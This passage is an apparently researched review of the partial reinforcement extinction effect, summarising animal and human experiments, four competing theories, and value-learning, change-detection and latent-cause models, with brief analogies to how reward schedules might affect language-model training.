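In memory tests after extinction, the 50% group in the weak-shock experiment froze more than either of the other groups. The groups also differed on these tests in the experiment with twice as many trials, but the paper's text and figure caption are inconsistent about which group froze more. The evidence that the schedule had no effect during extinction is therefore clearer than the evidence that it had no effect on later recall.

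Cazares suggests that the trials may have been too close together, since studies with one trial per session and more sessions have found a clearer PREE. Freezing is also a stereotyped defense against predators and may be less sensitive to reinforcement schedules than looking for food is. Earlier studies of fear in rodents had mixed results, although people have consistently shown a PREE after fear conditioning.

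The other experiments used food, so nothing special about freezing can explain their results. In *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning*, Sanderson, Austen and colleagues (2025) varied how reliably a cue led to reward while keeping the rate of reward during the cue the same. They gave mice one cue that lasted 20 seconds on average and always ended with a sugar pellet, and another that lasted 10 seconds on average and ended with a pellet half the time. Both cues therefore supplied one pellet for every 20 seconds of exposure. The mice heard or saw the shorter cue twice as often, so they got the same number of pellets from each.

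With this matching, the mice learned to check the food tray at similar rates during the two kinds of cue, and they stopped at similar rates when the pellets ended. This was true in an experiment with 31 mice, in which separate groups had the reliable and unreliable cues, and in another with 16 mice that each had both. Bayesian analyses favored no effect by a factor of at least about 2 in the first experiment and 3 in the second. This is fairly weak evidence, so a small PREE could have gone undetected.

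Just after a cue ended without a pellet, the mice checked the tray more if that cue had always led to food. This shows they had learned how reliable each cue was, but it did not affect how quickly they gave up. Sanderson and colleagues contrast this result with experiments by Harris and colleagues, who matched reward rates in the same way and found a PREE in rats. Mice have also shown a PREE in runways and in some fear experiments where researchers did not match the rates. Uneven reward rates could therefore explain some of the effect in mice, but they can't explain all of it in rats.

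### Experiments with people and payments

Partial reward can make people persist longer after rewards end but still reduce how often they perform the behavior overall, because they perform it less during training. In *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis*, Hochman and Erev (2013) had people choose between a promoted option and an alternative. People who were rewarded only some of the time chose the promoted option less often during training than people who were always rewarded, but were more likely to stay with it during extinction. The decrease during training was much larger than the increase during extinction.

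In a second experiment, partial reward reduced choices of the promoted option overall when the alternative was relatively attractive and increased them when it was relatively unattractive. The standard extinction test, which offers no alternative, may therefore exaggerate the benefit of partial reward.

Hochman and Erev explain these choices with a model in which people recall similar past occasions and choose the option that gave the best results then. The model fitted best when similar occasions were defined as those that followed the same four outcomes. After four failures in a row, someone trained with 50% reward may remember other runs of four failures followed by success, while someone trained with continuous reward has no such memory.

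Their review of earlier work found that most within-subject laboratory studies and field studies reported worse performance under partial reward. Tree planters, for example, were less productive on partial schedules, even when those schedules paid more on average. Field results vary, however. *Intermittent Reinforcement and the Persistence of Behavior* (Hogarth and Villeval, 2010) cites a study in which giving tokens to about one bus passenger in three increased ridership more effectively than giving them to every passenger.

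Hogarth and Villeval's experiment, published by the Institute for the Study of Labor (IZA), paid 210 people, mostly students, to count letters in meaningless paragraphs. Everyone had to complete 15 two-minute periods and could then leave at any time up to period 35. Each period cost one point to enter. One group earned a point per correct answer in every period. The other two groups earned three points per correct answer, but one earned them only in every third period and the other only in a random third of periods. Payment stopped for everyone after period 20, without warning.

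| Paid periods | People | Left before payment stopped | Still working in period 35 | Average last period | Average correct answers | Average points after fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every period | 89 | 20% | 2% | 23.2 | 66.9 | 37.3 |
| Every third period | 36 | 25% | 8% | 26.4 | 84.3 | 33.4 |
| A random third | 85 | 36% | 20% | 25.5 | 80.8 | 35.7 |

(The figures for correct answers come from only 106 people because of a recording error in the earlier sessions.)

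The three groups performed about equally well for the first 20 periods. After that, most people who had been paid every period soon left, and those who stayed made less effort. Among people who reached period 20, those on the random schedule worked an estimated 6.6 periods longer than those paid every period, and those on the fixed schedule an estimated 5.6 periods longer. Some people in these two intermittent groups were paying to keep working without earning anything, which helps explain why the groups gave more correct answers but ended up with slightly fewer points.

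Random payment also made people more likely to leave early. The average for that group therefore combines people who gave up while the task still paid with people who carried on long after it had stopped paying. The evidence that randomness itself increases persistence is weaker, because the two intermittent groups did not differ significantly in when they left. Each payment to these groups was also three times as large as the continuous group's, to keep possible earnings similar, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of how often people were paid from the effect of how much they received each time.

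### Conditions that favor each outcome

The influence on the effect's direction with the clearest support is whether a subject learns one schedule or several, because Svartdal obtained opposite results with the same task. An ordinary PREE is more likely when each subject learns a single schedule. When schedules alternate, a reversal is more likely if they share the same response, although the evidence for this comes mainly from comparing Svartdal's task with Kruse and Overmier's. None of these experiments varied the number of responses while keeping the species and the rest of the procedure the same.

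When two intermittent schedules alternate within a session and each has its own signal, the richer one tends to produce more persistence. Richer reward can also produce more persistence after separate training if researchers measure persistence by missed rewards instead of time. When a good alternative is available, partial reward has less total benefit, but its effect during extinction does not necessarily reverse. In Hochman and Erev's first experiment, partial reward still increased persistence after rewards stopped, but this gain was smaller than the loss before they stopped.

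It is harder to say when the effect will disappear. Matching reward rates removed it in mice but not in rats, and the evidence on trial spacing conflicts. Cazares suspects that widely spaced training would make the effect more likely, while *Avian Emotions* describes evidence that short gaps between trials promote it in birds, which also show it with longer gaps.

Developers usually train a language model on many kinds of task, some with more reliable verifiers than others, so a single learner with one set of weights is trained on several reward schedules. If the analogy with animals holds at all, the closest comparison is with the within-subject experiments, which give no firm basis for predicting that the behaviors with the least reliable rewards will be the hardest to change.

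## Experiments that test why the effect occurs

Researchers don't agree on what causes the PREE, which makes it harder to predict when the effect will appear, disappear or reverse. Four explanations have guided most of the experiments. All four account for the basic result, so the informative experiments are those where the explanations predict different results.

### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is discrimination theory, which *Resistance to Extinction* credits to Mowrer and Jones. On this view, a partially rewarded rat takes longer to notice that the food has stopped because food was sometimes missing during training.

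Amsel's theory adds an emotion, frustration, to the explanation. *Frustrative nonreward* (Green, Leibenluft and colleagues, 2026), a review of a century of research, defines frustration as the negative state an animal enters when a reward is unexpectedly missing, smaller, late or out of reach. A rat that finds food at the end of a runway on only some trials learns to expect food, so an empty cup frustrates it. The runway begins to remind the rat of this frustration, which makes it hesitate. But on some trials it runs anyway and finds food, so anticipated frustration is repeatedly followed by reward and eventually encourages the rat to run. When the food stops for good, frustration pushes this rat to keep running, but causes a rat that found food on every trial to back off.

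Amsel's idea drew on an experiment by Pavlov, who repeatedly shocked dogs on the leg and then fed them. The dogs began to salivate at the shock instead of pulling the leg away. Psychologists call this counterconditioning.

Capaldi's sequential theory explains persistence using only the rat's memory of unrewarded trials. Suppose a rat makes two runs without food and then one with food. On the third run it remembers the two unrewarded trials and gets food, so it learns to run when it has that memory. Early in extinction it has the same memory, so it keeps running. A rat on continuous reinforcement has never earned food while remembering an unrewarded trial.

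Gallistel and Gibbon proposed that animals compare how long they have gone without reward with how long a reward usually takes. Suppose a tone lasts 10 seconds. If food follows every tone, a rat gets one pellet per 10 seconds of tone, and if food follows half the tones, it gets one per 20 seconds. After six tones without food, a rat fed after every tone has waited six times as long as usual, and a rat fed after half of them has waited three times as long. If rats give up when the wait reaches six times its usual length, the first rat will stop responding after six tones without food and the second after twelve.

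Each explanation implies a different way to shrink or remove the effect:

| Explanation | Change that should shrink or remove the PREE |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | Make the start of extinction equally obvious to both groups |
| Frustration | Keep the animals from feeling frustrated during partial training |
| Sequential | Arrange the trials so that reward never follows an unrewarded trial |
| Rate comparison | Give both groups the same expected time per reward |

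### Noticing that conditions have changed

The experiments by Jenkins and Theios, which put a block of reliable reward between partial training and extinction, count against the simplest form of discrimination theory. So does a 2006 experiment by Boughner and Papini that Seitz and colleagues cite, in which the PREE survived a change of surroundings at the start of extinction. New surroundings should make it clear to both groups that something is different. (They need not tell a rat that the food has gone, however, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from the added block.)

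In *Mechanisms of the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Sydney, Chan tested whether a period without reward before training changes how quickly rats learn on a partial schedule compared with a continuous one. It should if partially rewarded rats persist because extinction resembles their training. But this period did not affect learning on either schedule. The result is a problem for any theory based on the similarity between training and extinction, including Capaldi's. A defender could reply that nonreward before training is not really like nonreward later, because a rat that has never had food from a cue has no reason to expect any. Green and colleagues draw the same distinction between plain nonreward and the loss of an expected reward.

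A newer version of discrimination theory treats the problem as state inference. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* suggests that partial reward blurs the difference between the "reward available" and "reward stopped" states, so the animal may treat both as a single situation. An animal that stores extinction as a separate situation can go back to its old behavior when the original situation seems to have returned. If partial training makes the animal merge the two, its behavior should take longer to extinguish but be less likely to come back after a rest or a free reward.

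### Time or trials

Rate comparison predicts that the PREE will disappear if the reliable cue is lengthened, as Sanderson and colleagues did with mice, so that the expected wait for food is the same for both cues. Several experiments on rats contradict this prediction.

*A partial reinforcement extinction effect despite equal rates of reinforcement* (Haselgrove, Aydin and Pearce, 2004) found the partial reinforcement extinction effect (PREE) in four experiments. Bouton, Woods and Todd (2014) also found a PREE in rats after equalizing the expected waits for reward. In a second experiment, they varied how quickly time and trials built up during extinction. The partially rewarded rats were still more persistent when responding was plotted against the number of expected waits that had passed, but not when it was plotted against the number of trials that should have produced a reward.

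Chan and Harris (2017), in *Extinction of Pavlovian conditioning*, more directly separated the effect of time without food from that of the number of trials. The partially rewarded cue lost its advantage in persistence when rats received extra extinction trials with it, but not when the trials were lengthened to add the same amount of time without food. This may be because, as Sanderson and colleagues describe, an animal can't be sure that food isn't coming until the trial ends. It would then learn that food had not come three times from three 10-second tones, but only once from a single 30-second tone.

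In *The partial reinforcement extinction effect*, Chan and Harris (2019) fitted a curve to each rat's responses to estimate when its responding began to fall after food stopped. Compared with rats that had received food on every trial, rats that had received it on 33% of trials took about three times as many trials to reach that point, and rats that had received it on 20% took five times as many. These multiples would result if every rat's responding began to fall after the same number of expected rewards had gone missing. By that measure, the partially rewarded rats were no more persistent than the others, and they took more trials because each unrewarded trial was weaker evidence that food had stopped.

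Harris, Kwok and Gottlieb (2019), in *The Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect Depends on Learning About Nonreinforced Trials*, changed the rate of reward without adding any unrewarded trials. One cue always led to one pellet and another always led to two. If rats track pellets per minute, they should notice the loss of two pellets sooner, but the researchers found no reliable difference in extinction. The same experiments produced an ordinary PREE when they compared a cue that led to food half the time with one that always did. Rate comparison could still explain the pellet result if rats count meals rather than pellets, because the one-pellet and two-pellet cues would then have the same rate. Counting meals would not explain the results of the experiments that equalized the time per reward.

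Other evidence shows that time still matters. *Reconceptualized Associative Learning* gives the example of an experimenter who delivers food at random moments and then stops. The animals eventually stop searching, which can be explained by their noticing that the rate of food has dropped, but not by their counting missed trials, since there are no trials and food was never due at a particular moment. Chan's thesis also reports a PREE when food continued during the test at a much lower rate than in training. Chan concluded that rats learn both what happens on each trial and how long a reward should take.

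Unlike these rats, the mice tested by Sanderson and colleagues behaved as rate comparison predicts, even though they had learned how reliable each cue was. It isn't clear why rats use this information in extinction and mice apparently don't.

### Persistence attached to one cue

Harris and colleagues then tested whether persistence depends on a cue's own chance of reward or on what the rat learns from unrewarded trials. They trained rats with one cue presented alone (A) and together with a second cue (AX). In one version, A always led to food and AX only sometimes did, and in the other this was reversed.

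When AX was unreliable, rats kept responding to it longer than to A. When A was unreliable, responding to A and AX declined at the same speed, even though AX had always led to food. If persistence depended only on how often each arrangement led to food, responding to A should have lasted longer in this second version. Harris and colleagues conclude that rats attach what they learn from unrewarded trials to the cues that distinguish those trials. In the first version, X marked the unreliable trials, so A by itself produced no extra persistence. In the second, A had gone unrewarded by itself, so AX, which contains A, produced extra persistence too.

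These results weaken both rate comparison and any theory in which the rat's behavior depends only on a cue's overall chance of reward. They also strengthen an objection to Amsel's and Capaldi's theories that Rescorla's 1999 experiment raised. As Seitz and colleagues explain, when reliable and unreliable cues alternate, some trials with the reliable cue come just after an unrewarded trial with the unreliable one. The animal then earns food from the reliable cue while frustrated, or while remembering a missing reward. During extinction it is in that condition on nearly every trial, whichever cue is present, so it should persist equally with both. Yet Rescorla's pigeons, and rats in several later experiments, kept responding longer to the unreliable cue.

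Amsel believed that an animal learns to anticipate frustration in a particular situation. His theory can be repaired if the animal can anticipate frustration at one cue and not another. Capaldi's theory can be repaired if the animal remembers what happened the last time each cue appeared, instead of what happened on the last trial. Neither repair follows from the original theory, and each makes the theory harder to test.

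### Predictable reward

Sequential theory has some support from experiments on the order of trials. *The sequencing of trials during partial reinforcement affects subsequent extinction* reports that order affects extinction, as Capaldi argued. For the theory to hold, rats must also learn that a run of unrewarded trials ends in food. Most experiments cannot show whether they learn this, because researchers usually mix runs of different lengths at random, so the rats cannot anticipate the next reward.

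In *Learning about trial sequences disrupts the partial reinforcement extinction effect*, Jiao and Harris (2024) trained rats with a single fixed sequence of trials. A rat counted as having learned the sequence if it responded more on the trials that were about to produce food. The partial reinforcement extinction effect appeared only in rats that had not learned the sequence, whereas sequential theory implies that the rats that had learned it should be especially persistent.

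A fixed sequence of rewards also has fixed timing, so the rats might have been timing the food instead of counting unrewarded trials. In a follow-up, Wilcher and colleagues trained four groups of rats, varying the timing and sequence of rewards across groups. The rats predicted food from the time since the last reward, not from the sequence. A PREE appeared only in the groups that could not predict the food.

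Capaldi's defenders can use the follow-up to partly answer Jiao and Harris. Rats that were only timing the food had not learned a sequence, so their behavior could not show what sequence learning does. But this reply also removes the evidence that rats learn such sequences at all.

Both studies suggest that the PREE depends on uncertainty. Suppose food comes on exactly every third trial. A rat that knows this ignores two empty trials, but a third in a row is a clear sign that something has changed. If food comes on a random third of trials, three empty ones in a row are common, so the rat learns little from them. Food comes equally often in both cases, so the number of missed rewards alone cannot explain why only the random schedule produces a PREE.

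Frustration theory does better here than sequential theory, because an animal is frustrated only if it expected a reward. A rat that knows a trial will be unrewarded has no reason to be frustrated, so it cannot learn to run while frustrated. State inference also fits, for the reason given in the example. However, predictability may matter less for people. In Hogarth and Villeval's counting task, people paid in every third period persisted about as long as those paid in a random third of periods.

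### Removing the response

Seitz, Stolyarova and Blaisdell propose a fifth explanation, in which each unrewarded peck strengthens a separate tendency not to peck. This tendency grows quickly at first and then levels off. On this account, a pigeon trained on a partial schedule has done much of this learning before extinction begins, so extinction adds little, whereas a pigeon trained on a continuous schedule has done none of it and quickly learns not to peck.

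If unrewarded pecks are the cause, preventing them should remove the effect. The researchers trained four pigeons with four colored rectangles on a screen. Pecking a white circle always earned grain during two of the colors, and on about a quarter of trials during the other two. For one of these unreliable colors, the circle was missing whenever there was no grain to earn. After 12 daily sessions, the pigeons had six sessions in which pecks earned nothing during three of the colors and the circle was always present.

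Pecking declined more slowly during the ordinary unreliable color than during the reliable one. During the color with the missing circle, it declined about as fast as during the reliable one. Seitz and colleagues argue that both Amsel and Capaldi would have predicted persistence for the color with the missing circle, because that color had still appeared many times without food.

Four birds is a very small sample, and the result also depends on how the researchers measured pecking. They expressed it as a proportion of each color's level on the first day of extinction. On that day, pecking surged during the reliable color and the color with the missing circle, but not during the ordinary unreliable one. If pecking fell from 6 pecks per trial to 2 during one color and from 3 to 2 during another, the proportions would be 33% and 67%, even though the birds ended up pecking equally often. Seitz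 and colleagues acknowledge that most of their PREE came from the first-day surge.

Another difficulty is that the pigeon could tell from the missing circle that no grain was coming. Whenever the circle appeared with that color, pecking it produced grain, so the combination was in effect on continuous reinforcement. An explanation based on uncertainty predicts the same result without any learning about unrewarded pecks. Some birds also pecked at the empty spot where the circle would have been, so the design did not fully prevent unrewarded pecks.

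The theory also predicts that the PREE will appear only the first time an animal goes through extinction, because after that the continuously rewarded animals have also learned not to respond. In the runway experiment by Calef and colleagues, however, the difference between the two groups of rats lasted beyond the first extinction phase, which counts against this prediction.

### Drugs, brain lesions and frustration

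The frustration explanation of the PREE needs evidence that missing rewards frustrate rats. The classic test used two runways end to end, with food at the end of each. Rats ran faster in the second runway when they unexpectedly found no food in the first. Frustration may have made them run faster, or eating may simply have slowed the other rats down. Green and colleagues describe a lever-box version that supports both explanations. When the two parts of a trial were two seconds apart, rats responded more after a missing reward than after food. The difference disappeared as the gap grew to 20 seconds, partly because rats responded less after a missing reward and partly because they responded more after food.

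The most direct evidence for Amsel's theory comes from chlordiazepoxide, a drug that reduces anxiety. If partially rewarded rats persist because they have learned to run while frustrated, a drug that dulls frustration should prevent that learning. Chlordiazepoxide did eliminate the PREE in runway experiments, and it had a similar effect in a task with sugar water. Rats used to a strong solution normally drink much less when they suddenly get a weak one, but the drop is smaller if they have missed rewards before. When researchers gave rats the drug before the unrewarded sessions, those sessions no longer reduced the drop.

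But chlordiazepoxide also impairs memory. Green and colleagues report that rats given the drug after their first session with the weaker solution recovered more slowly, apparently because they stored a poorer memory of the change. If the drug weakens the memory of missing rewards, Capaldi's theory would also predict a smaller PREE.

The evidence from the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, is just as ambiguous. Damage to it eliminated the PREE in runways, a finding Green and colleagues present alongside the drug results. But temporarily inactivating part of the hippocampus did not change rats' reaction to weaker sugar water, a standard test of frustration. The inactivation did make rats keep choosing a lever that used to give a larger reward. The hippocampus therefore seems to matter more for using information about lost rewards than for being upset by the loss. A theory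 based on memory or state inference could explain the runway results equally well.

Breeding experiments support frustration theory in a different way. Since the 1960s, researchers have bred one strain of rats for learning quickly to avoid a shock and another for learning slowly. The slow strain reacts more strongly to cuts in reward and also shows a larger PREE. The theory would predict this, since a rat that feels more frustration has more of it to associate with food. But generations of breeding may have changed many other things, including how the rats learn.

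Researchers recently found a possible brain mechanism for the effect. Many dopamine neurons become less active when an expected reward is missing, which matches a negative prediction error. In rats that had to repeat a series of actions for an uncertain reward, other dopamine neurons became more active about 0.2 seconds later. When the researchers used light to stimulate dopamine fibers at moments of missing reward, rats kept seeking the reward even after complete extinction. Green and colleagues connect this second group of neurons with counterconditioning. The experiment shows that a signal triggered by a missing reward can cause persistence, but it doesn't show that the signal is an emotion.

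### Transfer of persistence to new tasks

Frustration theory also predicts that persistence will carry over from one task to another, because a rat that has learned to keep going when frustrated should do so wherever it feels frustrated. The simple forms of the discrimination and rate comparison accounts do not predict this, because a rat that starts a new task with reliable reward has only reliable reward to compare with extinction.

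Green and colleagues describe an experiment that fits Amsel's prediction. Rats first received partial reinforcement in one apparatus. They then learned a different response in a different apparatus, driven by a different need, with a reward every time. When that reward stopped, they kept responding longer than rats without the earlier partial training.

Transfer also occurs between different types of disappointment. In one experiment, some rats were switched from strong to weak sugar water and kept on it until they were drinking normally again, while others had only one session with the weak solution. Both groups then learned to run down an alley for food. Rats usually slow down sharply when this food reward is cut, but the rats that had fully recovered from the switch to weak sugar water did not. This fits the counterconditioning explanation, in which animals learn to tolerate frustration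 by continuing through it and have more chance to learn the longer they continue.

The rats could also have learned something less emotional, such as that rewards in laboratories vary and often come back. In sequential theory, transfer occurs because the memory of a missing reward is similar enough from task to task to prompt the same response. So transfer is a serious problem for theories based only on the reward history of the current task, but it doesn't show that frustration is the cause.

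It also has to be reconciled with the experiments by Harris and colleagues, in which persistence learned with AX did not even spread to A. Rats may keep schedules separate when they meet them side by side with distinct signals, and generalize when they meet them one after another with no signal marking the change. That would fit the contrast between the two sets of experiments, though none of them compared the arrangements directly. For a learner trained on many tasks at once, this difference would determine whether unreliable reward on one task makes the learner more persistent on that task alone or on all of them.

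### Explanations that do not require emotion

Most of these explanations could apply to a system that feels nothing. Rate comparison needs a clock and a record of how often rewards come. Discrimination and sequential theory need a memory of recent outcomes that can influence the next action. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* cites a simulation by Redish and colleagues in which a reinforcement-learning agent used the time since its last reward to tell which state it was in, and showed a PREE. Even in animals, emotion may not always be necessary. *Avian Emotions* notes that when trials come close together, a lingering trace of the last outcome can produce the same behavior as an emotional memory.

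The causal structure of frustration theory does not need the emotion that the full theory requires. A language model that often succeeds after seeing an error message could learn to treat errors as a cue to continue, much as Amsel's rats do with frustration. Like sequential theory, this version requires the failure to be visible to the model, so it would not apply to verifier mistakes that the model is never shown.

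*Incentive or Habit Learning in Amphibians?* describes an experiment in which toads traveled down a runway to reach a pool of water. Toads that always found water learned faster than toads that found it only on some trials. They also took longer to stop when the water was gone, which is the reverse of the usual result in rats. Both groups took up similar amounts of water on rewarded trials, so a difference in absorption cannot explain the result. The paper's interpretation is that each reward strengthens the toad's habit, but the toad does not learn to expect the reward, so a missing reward violates no expectation. An artificial learner with no memory of recent outcomes and no expectation of reward might behave more like these toads, with its most reliably rewarded responses lasting longest.

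## Mathematical models of extinction

The toads, whose most reliably rewarded response lasted longest, behaved as the simplest mathematical model of reward learning predicts. In that model, the learner keeps a single number for each response, its value. After every trial it moves the number part of the way toward the reward it has just received:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here r is the reward, r − V is the prediction error, and the learning rate α is the fraction of the error that the learner corrects each time. Psychologists call this the Rescorla–Wagner rule, and many reinforcement-learning algorithms contain a version of it.

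### Value learning predicts the opposite effect

Suppose that α is 0.1 and an animal stops responding once the value falls below 0.2. A reward of 1 on every trial brings the value up to 1.0, and the same reward on half the trials brings it to about 0.5. In extinction r is always 0, so each trial removes a tenth of whatever value is left. After n trials the value is

Vₙ = V₀ × 0.9ⁿ

An animal that starts with a value of 1.0 falls to 0.206 after 15 trials and 0.185 after 16, so it stops after 16. An animal that starts at 0.5 falls to 0.194 after nine trials and stops there. The continuously rewarded animal persists longer, which is the reverse of the PREE.

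Changing the learning rate or the threshold doesn't produce a PREE, because both animals' values shrink by the same proportion on each trial and the higher one always takes longer to reach the threshold. If each animal instead stops at a fixed fraction of its starting value, both stop at the same time, so there is still no PREE. Random clustering of rewards also makes little difference. On a 50% schedule it moves the value above and below 0.5, but even starting extinction at 0.6 would delay stopping by only two trials.

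*Reconceptualized Associative Learning* raises the deeper objection that the rule can't be applied without specifying when a reward has failed to arrive. Rescorla and Wagner faced this problem in 1972 when they simulated rats that received shocks at random moments. They divided each session into imaginary two-minute trials and lowered the predicted value after every trial without a shock. But only the tone in the experiment lasted two minutes. One-minute trials would have added many more "missing" shocks but no real ones, and as the imaginary trials get shorter, the predicted values shrink toward zero. The objection is weaker when a reward is due at a definite point, such as the end of a runway.

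### Detecting that reward has stopped

An animal could instead treat each missing reward as evidence about whether rewards are still available. Suppose that reward came with probability p during training. If nothing has changed, the probability of k misses in a row is (1 − p)ᵏ. If reward has stopped, misses are certain and the probability is 1. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the misses favor "stopped" over "still available", is therefore

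1 / (1 − p)ᵏ

An animal that starts with even odds will have odds equal to this ratio after k misses. To reach 20 to 1, it needs

k ≥ ln 20 / −ln(1 − p)

This gives very different results from value learning:

| Rewarded trials in training | Misses needed for odds of 20 to 1 | Expected rewards missed by then | Misses needed for value to fall below 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 1.8 | 15 |
| 50% | 5 | 2.5 | 9 |
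| 10% | 29 | 2.9 | None, since it starts at 0.1 |

The number of misses rises steeply as reward becomes rarer, but the number of expected rewards missed (k × p) stays between about 2 and 3. When p is small, −ln(1 − p) is almost equal to p, so k × p levels off near ln 20, or about 3.0. The range does not hold when reward is nearly certain, because an animal rewarded 99% of the time needs only one miss, which makes k × p about 1.

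The same reasoning applies when food comes at random moments instead of in trials. If the average rate is λ, the probability of no food in a time T is e^(−λT), so the odds reach 20 to 1 when λT is 3.0. The animal therefore gives up after going without food for as long as three meals used to take on average, whether meals came every minute or every hour.

Experiments had found that the number of unrewarded trials animals take to stop responding is inversely proportional to the earlier chance of reward. Gallistel (2012) asked whether an ideal change detector would show the same relation. The calculation suggests that it would, at least roughly, when rewards are uncommon. The pigeon data cited in *Reconceptualized Associative Learning* fit this well, since birds rewarded on one trial in ten took ten times as many unrewarded trials to stop responding as birds rewarded on every trial. The multiples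 that Chan and Harris found in rats also fit well.

A real animal doesn't know p in advance, and reward might become rarer without stopping. *Reconceptualized Associative Learning* therefore proposes a detector that estimates the chance of reward from experience. At each moment it looks back over the record and compares the estimate up to some earlier trial, p, with the estimate from the whole record, q:

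D = nₑ × [p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))]

The term in brackets measures how far apart the two estimates are, and nₑ is an effective sample size that gives more weight to longer records. It equals i / (1 + i/n), where i is the number of trials up to the earlier point and n is the number up to now. The detector registers a change when the largest D in the record exceeds a criterion. In simulations with reward on 75%, 50%, 33% or 10% of training trials, a criterion of 3.3 reproduced the pigeons' pattern. The paper equates this criterion with odds of 100 to 1 in favor of a change.

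Without chance fluctuations, this detector needs 48 misses after 100 training trials at 50% reward and 195 after 100 trials at 10%. At those reward rates, the animal would have expected 24 and about 20 rewards over that many trials, so the number of misses needed is roughly inversely proportional to the reward rate. But the formula also implies that longer training slows detection, with 84 misses needed after 400 training trials at 50%. This fits poorly with the evidence that animals given more rewards often extinguish faster.

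Some other results don't fit change detection either. Shull and Grimes found that rats on richer schedules went through more missed pellets before slowing down, whereas the model implies a roughly constant number. The experiments by Jenkins and Theios are also a problem, because the detector discards the data from before the latest change it has found. After a long enough block of continuous reward, all the animals should therefore expect a reward every time and give up equally quickly when rewards stop. To explain why the animals that had earlier received partial reward persisted longer, the model would have to use its memory of earlier conditions as well as its current estimate.

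### Sorting experience into situations

Redish and colleagues added such a memory in *Reconciling reinforcement learning models with behavioral extinction and renewal* (2007). They started from a problem that affects value learning even when every reward is reliable. Extinguished responses often return quickly, for example when the animal moves to different surroundings (renewal). If extinction only lowered the learned value, the response should not return until new rewards had rebuilt that value, so extinction must involve something besides unlearning.

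Their agent combines value learning with a process that recognizes situations. On each trial, it compares the cues it observes, including the time since the last reward, with the situations it knows and picks the closest match. It then chooses an action using the values stored for that situation and corrects those values with the prediction error, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. If expected rewards repeatedly fail to arrive, the agent creates a new situation with its own values. It learns there that pressing the lever earns no reward, but the values for the old situation don't change. When the old cues return, the agent uses those values and presses the lever again.

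After continuous reward, a run of unrewarded trials is unlike anything the agent has experienced, so it soon splits them off as a new situation. An agent trained on partial reward takes longer to do this because unrewarded trials were already part of the original situation. Until it makes the split, it keeps acting on the old values, which is why the agent showed a partial reinforcement extinction effect (PREE) in simulation.

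### Inferring hidden causes

Redish and colleagues' agent assigns each moment to exactly one situation. *Context, Learning, and Extinction* (Gershman, Blei and Niv) reinterpreted this sorting as statistical inference. In its model, the animal assumes that a hidden condition, or latent cause, produces what it observes, and it estimates how likely each cause is to be active. The number of causes has no fixed limit, so the animal must also consider that it may have met a new one.

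Models of this kind often use a rule under which causes that have been active often are more likely to be active again. If an old cause has produced n trials, its probability on the next trial is proportional to n, and the probability of a new cause is proportional to a constant. Take a constant of 1 and an animal that has had 20 trials from a single cause. Before the next trial, the chance of a new cause is 1 in 21. Now a reward fails to arrive. Suppose that a new cause would produce a miss 95% of the time. If the old cause produced misses only 2% of the time, the probability of a new cause jumps to

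(1 × 0.95) / (1 × 0.95 + 20 × 0.02) = 70%

If the old cause produced misses half the time, the probability rises to only 9%. A single miss is enough to make the continuously rewarded animal suspect a new cause, but the partially rewarded one has little reason to. (The numbers are illustrative.)

*Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* traces this view of the PREE partly to a 2006 paper by Courville, Daw and Touretzky on how animals might learn in a changing world. The view shares discrimination theory's central idea, but replaces "harder to notice" with a probability that researchers can calculate.

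Cochran and Cisler (2019), in *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning*, propose a less demanding calculation, in which the animal doesn't reconsider its whole history on every trial. The learner keeps a value for each hidden state, along with its current belief that the state is active. It updates each value in proportion to that belief, so the value of a state it considers inactive hardly changes. After each outcome, belief shifts toward the states that best predicted that outcome. If no known state predicts well for long enough, the learner adds a new one.

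The learner also tracks the typical size of its prediction errors, which matters for the PREE. On a 50% schedule with rewards of 1, the learner expects 0.5 and is always wrong by 0.5, so an unrewarded trial produces an error of the usual size. On a continuous schedule, it expects 1 and might have a typical error of 0.2, so an unrewarded trial produces an error five times the usual size. The learner therefore soon shifts its belief to another state in the continuous case but keeps its belief in the original state in the partial case.

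In simulations, this model produced a PREE both with and without a block of continuous reward before extinction, although the block made the effect smaller. Cochran and Cisler ran five earlier models on the same two tests, and only the one by Redish and colleagues showed the effect in either. The models that failed included simple value learning and two models that infer hidden causes. Those two might have done better with other settings, since the comparison used a particular set for each model. Still, the result suggests that inferring hidden causes isn't enough to produce the effect, and that the details of how the animal decides when to switch matter a great deal.

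### Gradual extinction

If a sudden change makes an animal form a new memory and leave the old one unchanged, a gradual change might make it revise the old one. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* tested this in rats. All the rats first heard three tones, each ending with a foot shock. The next day they heard 24 more. Some rats received no further shocks, as in standard extinction. Others received five shocks that became less frequent, and a control group received five that became more frequent. No rats were shocked during the last nine tones.

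The researchers then measured how much the rats froze at the tone, either 30 days later or after two shocks without a tone had reminded them of the danger:

| Extinction | Tones that ended with a shock | Freezing at the end of extinction and 30 days later | Freezing at the end of extinction and after reminder shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 24%, then 28% | 13%, then 54% |
| Gradual | 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 | 30%, then 22% | 26%, then 32% |
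| Gradual reverse | 1, 6, 10, 13, 15 | 27%, then 34% | 23%, then 56% |

(Different rats took the two tests.)

Fear returned least in the gradual group, even though those rats had received more shocks than the standard group. The gradual and reverse groups both received five shocks but differed in the direction of change, so the number of shocks cannot explain why fear returned less in the gradual group.

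The evidence has weak points. The groups had only 8 to 16 rats each, and the gradual group did worse at first, freezing more than the standard group the day after extinction. In the reminder test, the gradual group also froze less before the tone began, which suggests that some of its advantage came from reduced fear of the box. *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2022) adds some support by citing a replication in people. But in an earlier experiment with rabbits, gradually weakening the unpleasant stimulus without making it rarer did not prevent recovery.

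The hidden-cause theory inspired this experiment, but the original model turned out not to predict its result. That model estimates the chance of a shock from the proportion of tones that ended with one. Counting the three tones on the first day, this is 8 out of 27 for both the gradual and the reverse group, so the model expects them to behave alike. Song and colleagues had to add four assumptions before the simulated rats behaved roughly like the real ones:

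- Causes that were active recently are more likely to be active now.
- Recent shocks count for more than earlier ones in estimating what a cause will do.
- Between sessions, the rat forgets its uncertainty and settles on the most likely explanation of what happened.
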